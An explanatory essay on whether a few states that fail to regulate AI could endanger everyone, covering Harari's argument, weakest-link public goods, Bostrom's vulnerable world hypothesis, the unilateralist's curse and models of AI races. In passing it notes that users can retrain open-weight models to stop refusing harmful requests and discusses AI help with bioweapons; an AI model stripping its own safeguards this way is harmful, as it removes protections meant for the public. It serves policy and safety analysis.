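# Can a few states that fail to regulate dangerous AI endanger everyone?

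## The argument and what it assumes

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through national law, with each deciding which uses to forbid, license or leave alone in its own territory. Some of the harms that people fear from AI would cross borders. For this reason, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in August 2024 that many societies, democracies and dictatorships alike, may regulate the dangerous uses of AI responsibly, but failure by even a handful could be enough to endanger all of humankind.

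Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, made the argument in an extract from *Nexus*, a history of information networks. The Guardian printed the extract on 24 August 2024, and CleanTechnica's *How “Move 37” Revealed The Perils Of AI* (2024) summarises it. Harari compares the problem to climate change, a global problem that can devastate even a country with excellent environmental laws, because those laws don't bind other countries.

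Harari had been making a related argument for years. In an interview about an earlier book, he told Worrall (2018), in *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*, that if the United States bans the genetic engineering of humans and China goes ahead, "very soon you will be tempted to break your own ban". Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, applied the same reasoning to autonomous weapons in a speech to the World Economic Forum. He said that almost every country will say it does not want killer robots but must develop them first because "we can't trust our rivals not to do it".

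In those earlier versions, a state without restraint does damage by leading other states to abandon theirs. In the 2024 version, it harms other countries directly, even if they keep their own rules. Either can happen without the other. A poor country whose criminals use AI to defraud foreigners gives its neighbours no reason to relax their laws. A great power that builds autonomous weapons could start an arms race without ever firing them.

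### Three cases

In the extract, Harari assumed that computers were not yet powerful enough to escape human control completely or to destroy civilisation by themselves. A united humanity could build institutions to regulate them. But humanity has never been united, so the danger he described came from people, both bad actors and good ones who disagree with each other.

Harari's first example is a paranoid dictator who hands unlimited power to a fallible AI, including the power to launch nuclear strikes. He thinks dictators are the weak spot in humanity's defences against AI. The weapons already exist, so the AI contributes only a decision, possibly a mistaken one, and it need not be very capable to do that. Harari stresses AI's ability to decide in the prologue to *Nexus*, where he says that knives and bombs do not themselves decide whom to kill, but AI can make decisions by itself. However,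 the example applies only to rulers who already command nuclear weapons, and few countries have any.

Terrorists who use AI to start a pandemic are a different sort of danger, because no government has to intend the harm. The government of the territory where they work only has to fail to stop them. Harari imagines a virus as deadly as Ebola, as contagious as Covid-19 and as slow to act as HIV, so that most people could already carry it by the time the first victims begin to die. Some AI developers seem to take the possibility of such an attack seriously. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that over 100 experts helped to guide, found that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This does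 not show that the models would provide such help, and a novice with good instructions would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The virus in Harari's example would also be much harder to make than a known pathogen.

In the remaining case, people use an AI developed in one country to flood others with fake news, fake money and fake humans, meaning programs that pass for people, until nobody can trust anything or anyone. In GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari*, Harari calls this "a social weapon of mass destruction" that frightens dictators as much as democratic leaders. But at a United Nations summit in 2023, according to The Sociable, he said he expected that "trust will collapse, and with it at least free society", while dictatorships might manage somehow. If he was right in 2023, this case threatens democracies rather than all of humankind, so it fits the conclusion of his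 argument less well than the pandemic does. The evidence of harm on that scale is also thin. Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings, which means AI can produce propaganda cheaply but does not amount to a general collapse of trust.

The massacres of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar, which involved misinformation on Facebook, are close to a precedent. In *Nexus*, Harari treats them as the first mass slaughter in which a non-human intelligence took part. James Ball, reviewing the book in the Spectator, objects that experts generally give the misinformation a smaller role than Harari does, and that the failure was human, because people at Facebook would not change the recommendation engine or hire enough moderators. This somewhat weakens Harari's claims about AI, but a company in one country still made choices that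 contributed to harm in another. That company was American, and weak rules in a small, obscure state played no part.

### Models, weights and compute

The number of states that could be the source of such harm depends on who can obtain the necessary AI. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that calculates with them. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model gives good outputs. Both training and running a model require chips, data centres and electricity, which people in the field call compute.

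A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. When better models appear, it is no longer at the frontier, but it keeps any dangerous abilities it had. By then, many more people may have a model that is just as capable.

Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. They can then refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them beyond the developer's control. Users can also retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests. Neither the developer nor its government can recall the copies. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Since running a model takes far less compute than training it, people may use such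 a model even in a country that could never build one.

### Which states, and how they fail to cooperate

Two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns...* (2026). The article covers the preliminary report published in July 2026 by a scientific panel that the United Nations describes as 40 independent experts from every region of the world. Harari does not think every country could build a frontier model. In The Week's *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'* (2025), he calls the United States and China the two AI superpowers, says that even India lacks the resources to compete with them alone, and gives Sri Lanka and Bangladesh "no chance".

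So the "handful" in his argument could include two different kinds of state. A great power that builds frontier models can create a new dangerous ability. A small state with weak rules can only let people use what others have built, whether they download it, steal it or pay for access. What the small state can contribute to a catastrophe therefore depends partly on decisions in the great powers, especially on which model weights their companies publish. Decisions in small states have little effect on what a great power can contribute.

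Harari's own emphasis has moved towards the great powers. In a conversation in London in October 2026, recorded in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he said that humans were still in control and that existing AI could do a lot of good in medicine and transport. He declined to call for a halt to AI development, and asked instead that nobody race to superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than humans. Most states cannot enter that race, so their failure to regulate matters only if the aim includes preventing the misuse of existing models, as in the pandemic and the flood of fakes.

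States also fail to cooperate in different ways. From here on, a non-cooperating state is one that does not restrain a dangerous AI use that others restrain. It may refuse to regulate. Harari told The Week that the Trump administration opposed any regulation of AI, and he worried that unregulated AI in finance could lead to a crash like that of 2008. A state that openly stays outside an agreement is a holdout. A government may also be willing to regulate but lack the means, with no agency that understands the technology and no police force that could find a laboratory misusing it. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, touches on this in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, where he ties AI safety in India and the Global South to "institutional readiness". Finally, a state may sign an agreement and secretly break it.

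These failures need different remedies. Pressure and inducements might move a government that refuses to regulate, but they don't help one that cannot enforce its own laws, which needs money and expertise. To guard against cheating, the parties to an agreement need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping it. Cheating also differs from the other failures because suspicion alone can start the race that Harari described at Davos, even if the suspected state is keeping its word.

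### The four premises

Harari does not set his argument out step by step. To get from weak rules in a few places to danger for everyone, it needs something like the following:

1. Some uses of AI can do harm worldwide.
2. A state with weak rules will contain someone able and willing to attempt such a use, or its government will attempt it.
3. The defences of other states will not stop the harm.
4. A few such states are enough.

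The claim about worldwide harm rests on tests of what models can do, records of incidents and expert opinion. Harari relies mostly on opinion. He cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than a third of whom gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which close to thirty governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This evidence shows that the worry is respectable, but not where the catastrophe would begin. A researcher who answered "10%" may have been thinking of a careful company in a well-regulated country that loses control of its own model, in which case the answer doesn't support an argument about states that fail to regulate.

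The argument assumes that a place with weak rules also has someone able and willing to build a virus. This premise is easy to overlook because weak rules can seem dangerous enough by themselves. Most places with weak rules have nobody trying to build a virus, and a country without good regulators may not have good virologists either. Measurements of how fast AI abilities spread help show whether people there are able to build one. The best guide to whether they are willing, and whether such people would move there from elsewhere, is the history of activities that have already settled where the law is lax. Lawyers and economists use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for moving an activity to a jurisdiction with weaker rules.

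Other states' defences include vaccines, border controls, software that detects fraud, and the threat of retaliation. Harari expects the threat of retaliation to weaken. Nuclear deterrence worked in the cold war because a missile leaves a trail from launchpad to target, whereas the victim of a cyberattack may not know who launched it, or even that it happened. Bengio and colleagues review evidence that groups with links to states already use AI tools in cyber operations. But defenders have AI too, so judging the danger also requires evidence of how far actual cross-border harms got and what stopped them. The danger may well differ among Harari's cases, since a bank can learn to catch fake money but very little can be done about a nuclear missile after launch.

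The comparison with climate change supports Harari less than it seems to on the remaining point, the number of states. Greenhouse gases add up, so a few small countries that ignored every climate agreement would barely change the temperature, while a few of the largest emitters could undo everyone else's work. The comparison shows that harm can cross borders into countries with good laws, but not that a few sources of harm are enough whatever their size. A pandemic is a better model for that, since one release in one place might be enough, much as one country that fails to vaccinate can keep a disease alive. Economists call the eradication of a disease a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on whoever contributes least. Economic theory helps to sort AI harms into those that add up and those that need only one source. Models of races bear on whether one state's lack of restraint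 spreads to others, and the history of treaties bears on whether earlier agreements survived with a few states outside them.

### Raising a risk and making it likely

Harari says that a few states *could* be enough to *endanger* everyone. That is weaker than saying that they will bring about a catastrophe, or even that one is probable. A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Suppose that in each non-cooperating state there is a 10% chance per year that someone attempts a catastrophic use of AI, that an attempt has a 10% chance of working technically, and that other countries' defences fail against 10% of the attempts that work. The numbers are invented. Multiplied together they give a chance *p* of one in a thousand per year for each state. With *n* such states, independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

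1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For five states, that comes to about 0.5%. This figure is a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If it stays the same for twenty years, the chance of a catastrophe during that time is about 9.5%.

On these numbers, five states do endanger everyone, in the ordinary sense of the word, and a government would be right to spend a lot of money on the problem. A catastrophe is still unlikely, even over two decades. The result also depends heavily on the three chances, none of which Harari estimates. If each is 1% rather than 10%, *p* falls to one in a million, and the risk from five states over twenty years falls to about one in ten thousand.

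The formula assumes that each state's risk is independent of the others', which may be wrong. If the danger comes from an open-weight model that anyone can download, the same dangerous ability becomes available on the same day in all five states and in the well-regulated ones. The well-regulated states also carry some risk of their own. They may have better police, but the two countries with most of the world's compute also have many skilled people, and if one of those people started a catastrophe, lax rules in a few other states would not be the cause.

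## Does the worst regulator set the global risk?

Harari's argument would be strongest if the state with the weakest rules determined how safe everyone is. Whether it does depends on how the efforts of many states combine. Economists have studied this question for public goods, such as clean air. A public good benefits everyone, including people who did not help provide it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others. This tempts people to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit while leaving others to provide it.

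### Sum, minimum and maximum

Suppose that country *i* puts an amount of effort *xᵢ* into a public good, and that *X* is the amount of the good that every country then enjoys. Economists traditionally assumed that efforts add up:

*X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described other possibilities. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the earlier article, gives the formula for a weakest-link good, where only the smallest effort counts:

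*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

For a best-shot good, only the largest effort counts:

*X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

If three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, everyone gets 16 units of a good that depends on the total, 2 units of a weakest-link good and 9 units of a best-shot good. If the country that gives least added one more unit, the weakest-link good would rise to 3 units and the best-shot good would stay at 9.

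Some goods fall between a simple sum and a pure weakest link. Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. If every weight is 1, the contributions add up. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the good is a pure weakest link. If the weights fall gradually, the smallest contributions matter most, but the larger ones still count.

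For a weakest-link good, no country has a reason to contribute more than the lowest contributor, because the extra is wasted. Each country also has a maximum it would be willing to contribute, however much the others gave. Hirshleifer shows that with two countries, both end up contributing the lower of the two maximums. The country willing to contribute more can therefore improve the outcome only by trying to change what the other does, not by doing more at home.

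But the country that contributes least cannot free ride either, because any cut it makes also reduces its own benefit. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the theory that free riding is least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. So a weakest-link problem is less hopeless than it sounds, provided that the states that contribute least want the good and are able to do their part.

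### What each type needs from an agreement

Barrett, in *Why cooperate?* (2007), a book on why countries do or do not supply global public goods, adds two more types. Mutual restraint is a benefit that exists only while every capable state refrains from doing something. Coordination is a benefit that countries get from all doing the same thing. The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces his classification in an essay on superintelligence, including his view of how hard it is to enforce an agreement of each type:

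| Type | What the supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement difficult? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or coalition | Asteroid defence, knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The country that does least | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless countries only need to coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
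| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time or building oil tankers | No, once enough countries take part |

A single best effort rarely needs enforcement because a country that gains more than it spends will often act alone. Countries mostly argue about who pays. For weakest links, the exception in the table depends on the last country's incentives. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?*, a systematic review of the economics of eradication, distinguishes two situations. In the first, each country would do its part if it were sure that all the others would, so reassurance is enough. In the second, the last country would gain nothing by joining even after everyone else had, so the others have to pay or penalise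 it.

A country may also be the weakest link because it has hardly any government, in which case penalties would do little good. According to Anomaly's (2009) review, Barrett suggests that a stable community of states might itself be a collective good, since failed states can spoil an effort that needs every country. That gives richer countries a selfish reason to help these states.

Mutual restraint costs no money, but states are always tempted to abandon it. Barrett's main example of success is the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945, even when nuclear powers fought non-nuclear states.

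### Which type is AI safety?

An AI Impacts essay classifies the technical work of making a superintelligence safe as a single best effort, because one country could do it and everyone could use the result. Keeping governments from seizing the benefits of superintelligence for themselves, however, requires mutual restraint. The essay assumes that governments will lead the development of superintelligence. In 2026 companies lead it, but the same distinction applies, since one laboratory could find a way to make AI safe, while every capable laboratory would have to exercise restraint.

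The comparison with asteroid defence has a limit, though. A telescope that finds asteroids does not make them more dangerous, but Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that research on AI safety can also make AI more capable, so a state may not want its rivals to have it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda by scientists from several regions, nevertheless holds that all nations gain from sharing certain safety research, including methods of verification and of evaluating risks, even with competitors.

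Blomquist and colleagues see elements of three types of public good in AI safety. Shared standards for assessing safety need contributions from many countries. Basic monitoring is a weakest link, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Breakthroughs in safety research are best shots. They also consider whether great powers might form what economists call a privileged group, actors with enough resources and enough to gain that they supply a public good whatever others do. A great power might enforce AI safety standards mainly to protect itself, which would also make other countries safer. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately may also provoke each other into racing, which would undo some of the benefit.

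Harari's three cases also belong to different types. Keeping dictators from letting an AI launch nuclear weapons requires mutual restraint, but only among the nine countries that have them. A flood of fake content is closer to an aggregate problem. Each source adds to the flood, so a small country that ignores its own fraudsters makes it only slightly worse, unless they produce an unusually large amount. Preventing an engineered pandemic is the weakest-link problem, but developing a vaccine against it is a best-shot problem, so the world could fail to prevent the pandemic and still be saved by a vaccine that came in time.

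Anomaly's criticism of Barrett's book also bears on AI. He says that the framework is appealing because everyone can recognise certain outcomes as beneficial whatever their morals, but that Barrett stretches it to matters on which people disagree, such as a ban on therapeutic cloning. Hardly anyone wants an engineered pandemic, whereas many people want more capable AI. Calling restraint a public good doesn't settle the disagreement about AI, because a government that refuses to slow down may sincerely think that slowing down is bad for everyone.

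### A worked example

The formula in the previous section gave every non-cooperating state the same risk and left the others out. A fuller version gives state *i* its own chance *pᵢ* of starting a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The world avoids catastrophe in a given year only if no state causes one, as with a weakest-link good. But when the states' risks are small, the global risk, *P*, is very close to their sum. The worst regulator therefore dominates the total only if its risk is large compared with all the other states' risks combined.

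Suppose, using invented numbers, that 190 careful states each have a yearly risk of 0.001% and five careless ones each have a risk of 0.5%. Then *P* is about 2.7%, and the five careless states account for about 93% of the hazard. Halving the risk in all 190 careful states would lower *P* only to about 2.6%, while halving it in the five careless ones would lower *P* to about 1.4%. In that case Harari is right, and a government that wanted to be safer should spend its money on reducing the risk abroad.

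This example assumes that a careless state is also capable. Suppose instead that the two leading states, which build the most capable AI, each have a risk of 0.5% despite decent regulation. Five states with lax rules but weak capabilities have 0.02% each, and the other 188 have 0.001% each. *P* is then about 1.3%. The two leaders account for about 78% of the hazard and the five lax states for about 8%, less than the 188 careful states combined. Without the lax states, *P* would still be about 1.2%.

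Both examples use the same formula, which does not favour either one. The choice between them depends on whether danger is determined more by a state's carelessness or by its capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI catastrophes might happen, supports a policy that would suit either case, in which states can coordinate without identical regulations but must pay attention to the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

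Both examples treat the risks as independent, which leaves out the effect of an open-weight model on many states at once. Suppose a company in one of the two leading states publishes the weights of a dangerous model, and the risk in each of the five lax states rises from 0.02% to 0.5%. *P* then rises from 1.3% to about 3.6%, and the lax states account for roughly two thirds of the hazard, although none of them has changed its laws. Counting catastrophes by where they would start would attribute most of the risk to the lax states, but the company's home state could have prevented the increase by stopping the publication. Defences also work across borders, so a good vaccine would lower every state's risk at once. One state's carelessness may also lead its rivals to take more risks, but capturing that effect requires a model of races.

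The risks might also share a common trigger. In the extreme case, whenever a catastrophe starts anywhere, one also starts in the riskiest states. *P* then equals the risk of one such state, which is 0.5% in both examples. The riskiest states in the first example are the careless ones, so the worst regulators do set the global risk, but in the second they are the two leaders, which regulate decently. In both examples, the risk is much lower than when the states fail independently.

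### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) considers what would follow if a technology made catastrophe so easy to cause that even very small risks per person were too much. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn.

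Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

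He distinguishes several ways in which the world could be vulnerable, and a few badly governed states would not matter equally in all of them:

- Destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups. Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- Powerful states gain the means to cause devastation and have strong incentives to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first wins. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might create this situation.
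- Very many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- A technology carries a hidden danger, and people would go ahead with it even if they coordinated perfectly, because they think it is safe.

The first of these fits Harari's pandemic. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. In the second case, he writes, it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack the means to stop its citizens from making one. The weakest link could be a liberal democracy, since he notes that the state might be otherwise well governed and reject such means out of respect for privacy.

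Bostrom argues that to deal with any black ball, the world would need extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software looks for suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's output.

One objection is that hardly anyone wants to destroy civilisation. Bostrom replies that among billions of people someone will, and that the terrorist groups Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He also estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one user or thousands to devastate civilisation. These points answer the objection about motive, but they don't show that any technology will ever be easy and destructive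 enough for such people to devastate civilisation with it, and the rest of the argument depends on that.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, criticises Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. He says that technologies grow out of earlier ones, so researchers could map them in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. Bostrom partly agrees. He allows that there may be clues to which technologies are dangerous, and recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He thinks this would gain time but would not help if defence stays harder than attack. Ćirković also fears that mass surveillance would radicalise people and so produce more of those who want destruction. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is weak evidence. If Bostrom is right that halving the number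 of such people would achieve little, then doubling it should not make things much worse.

Mass surveillance and world government could also do more harm than they prevent. Surveillance could protect a tyrant from rebellion, and if the wrong people captured a world government, no rival would remain to show that another way was possible. Bostrom raises these dangers himself and declines to say whether the benefits outweigh them. One commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online essay that criticises him, replied that he calls for mass surveillance only if a biological weapon appears that could kill billions in one use. His claim is indeed conditional, but he also doubts that the world could wait for such a weapon to appear, since there might be only days of warning and the system would take years to build. He suggests building it beforehand and leaving it mostly unused,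 and admits that even this would make oppression more likely.

### The unilateralist's curse

The danger so far has come from people who want to do harm or do not care. Good people who disagree with each other, whom Harari also mentioned, can also create this danger. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that all want what is best for the world and could each cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that spraying would do more harm than good, but the planet still cools because one country decides the opposite and sprays.

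This is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to pay too much. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought the price was too high. In the same way, the country that acts is the one with the most optimistic of many estimates, which is usually too optimistic.

In the model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of *N* actors estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *p* is the chance that one actor wrongly thinks a harmful action is good, the chance *P* that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the same formula as for equally risky states.

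Suppose that *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Then *p* is about 16%. *P* is 29% with two actors, about 50% with four, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty, even though no actor is selfish or biased.

For AI, the number of actors able to take an action, *N*, varies widely with the action. Only a few companies can train a frontier model. Many more may be able to publish the weights of a model that is a year or two behind. Bostrom and colleagues note that having everyone obey national law would not help, because the unilateralist's curse would then arise between nations, and the nation that viewed the action most favorably would be the most likely to allow it.

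Under the principle of conformity, people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so. They could share what they know, hold a vote, or demand a higher estimate before acting. In the model, four actors do best if each acts only when its estimate of the action's value is above 1. This cuts the chance that somebody takes the harmful action from 50% to about 9%. If the action were beneficial, with a true value of +1, there would still be a 94% chance that somebody took it, so the caution would rarely prevent a beneficial action.

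One objection is that much progress came from people who ignored a majority. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends the claim in its title. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the vote might properly include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the leak. They also accept that the curse may have done good on balance in the past, because other pressures made people too obedient. More importantly for AI, a leak or a heresy that turns out badly seldom ends in a pandemic, so a mostly good record from such recoverable gambles is poor evidence about irreversible ones.

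The model also assumes that the errors are independent, but governments read the same scientific reports and talk to one another. If they all made exactly the same error, twenty of them would be no more dangerous than one, so the real figure for twenty governments probably lies between 16% and 97%. The model also understates the risk by leaving out self-interest. A state that builds powerful AI expects to gain from it, which adds to any honest optimism.

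The curse can also work in reverse, when one actor can block something good. If a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it, the signatory most pessimistic about the treaty determines whether it takes effect.

An agreement that one state refuses to join might still reduce the risk a lot, depending on why that state refuses. With five states in the model, the chance that at least one takes the harmful action is 58%. If four of them commit not to take it and the fifth stays out, the chance falls to 16%, as long as the fifth is no more optimistic about the action than the others. But states do not stay out at random. If the fifth refuses because it is the most optimistic, it will act whenever any of the five would have, so the chance remains 58%.

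## Races in which one side does not slow down

In the last example, the state outside the agreement took the harmful action itself, but it could also do harm by making the states inside less careful. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic bomb might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, note that the physicists kept worrying until they tested the bomb in July 1945. The United States had gone ahead partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was also building a bomb, though Germany had surrendered by the day of the test.

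### Early models

In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, AI developers race to finish first and are tempted to sacrifice safety because winning is valuable. Each developer decides only once, so none can respond to a rival's choice. In 2024, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager asked how the risk depends on what states know about one another's capabilities and on how decisive winning would be.

In a preliminary draft, Stafford and colleagues asked when a state that is behind will take risks. In their model, two states compete to be the first to use a new technology, and their knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. Using a more capable version makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

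A state that is far behind does not cut corners on safety, because it would probably lose anyway. A state that could live with its rival's victory does not do so either. For example, Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might. The danger comes from a hostile state that is only a little behind, because it can win only by cutting corners. The shared risk falls if such a state catches up, but rises if a weak or moderately hostile one does.

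They also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states respond by using more dangerous versions of it. This stops once the technology is safe enough.

### When two rivals can hold each other back

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied the conditions under which two firms in that position would slow down without a government forcing them to.

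Each firm can set its speed anywhere from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which might represent safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, the firms share a risk of disaster that can grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm was ahead.

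Firm 1 earns profit at the rate exp(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂), where *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the two firms' capabilities and α > β > 0. Each firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race a little further and then pauses until either its rival or the safety threshold catches up. When the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at speed *g* and face no danger. If they are level but above the threshold, they wait for it to catch up, unless they are so far above it that waiting would do them more harm than good. In that case they race even under the pacing strategy, so restraint may no longer be possible once the firms are far above the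 threshold.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. Which equilibria exist depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the real, changing one:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and pacing forever is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
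- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the two firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worth the risk to them. The upper cutoff is what a firm gives up by pacing when its rival will race regardless. This cutoff is higher because the rival's progress hurts the firm whether it races or paces.

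In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is a half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls in the middle region. For each unit of its initial profit, a firm gets 0.345 if both race forever and 0.4 if both pace forever from a tie. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival always races gets only 0.340. That is 1.5% less than it would get by racing, so it races, although both firms would be 16% better off pacing. In the middle region, then, a non-cooperator does harm by making an otherwise careful firm race. In the low region the careful firm would have raced anyway, and in the high region it gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

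Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to how far the frontier is above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

The model so far assumes that each firm sees exactly what the other has built. In practice, companies develop models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* between building a model and deploying it. During the lag a firm can race unseen, and it gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. If *g* is a half, a six-month lag gives it a lead worth three months of racing. At low hazards, pacing fails however short the lag is. At high hazards, pacing can be sustained with any lag, although joint racing also becomes an equilibrium. Secrecy does the most harm at intermediate hazards, where pacing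 is possible only if the lag is below some maximum. In the example above, if the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, that maximum is about seven times as long as for a hazard of 0.6.

The players are firms that maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government has more than profits to lose in a disaster, and they note that concern for losses to society would make pacing easier. But a state laboratory that never has to sell its models might hide its progress for longer than a company could.

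### Trust and detection

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a slightly earlier model by the same economists, in which a firm that stops cannot restart. Only development is dangerous in this model, so the risk disappears once both firms have stopped. In their later model, a frontier above the safety threshold stays dangerous during a pause.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. The firm that stops first faces the same danger as before while its rival pulls ahead, and it cannot know how long this will last.

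In one model of a race between two firms, each suspects that its rival will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are willing to stop. Harari's remark at Davos about rivals who cannot be trusted describes this situation well. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection can at first make matters worse in this case, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. In a later model by the same researchers, quicker disclosure never makes pacing harder. The disagreement matters for policy because a modest improvement in monitoring might not help two governments that only partly trust each other.

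### How long a leader can wait

In both of these models, the firms can develop equally fast, so neither model can represent a weak rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) instead studies a leader and a follower with different research capacities. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to finish and runs a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrative inputs, not estimates.

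Let *F* be the leader's capability, which goes from 0 to 1 over this period, and *B* the follower's. The follower advances at the rate

d*B*/d*t* = *a* eᵞᵗ φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ max(*F* − *B*, 0)

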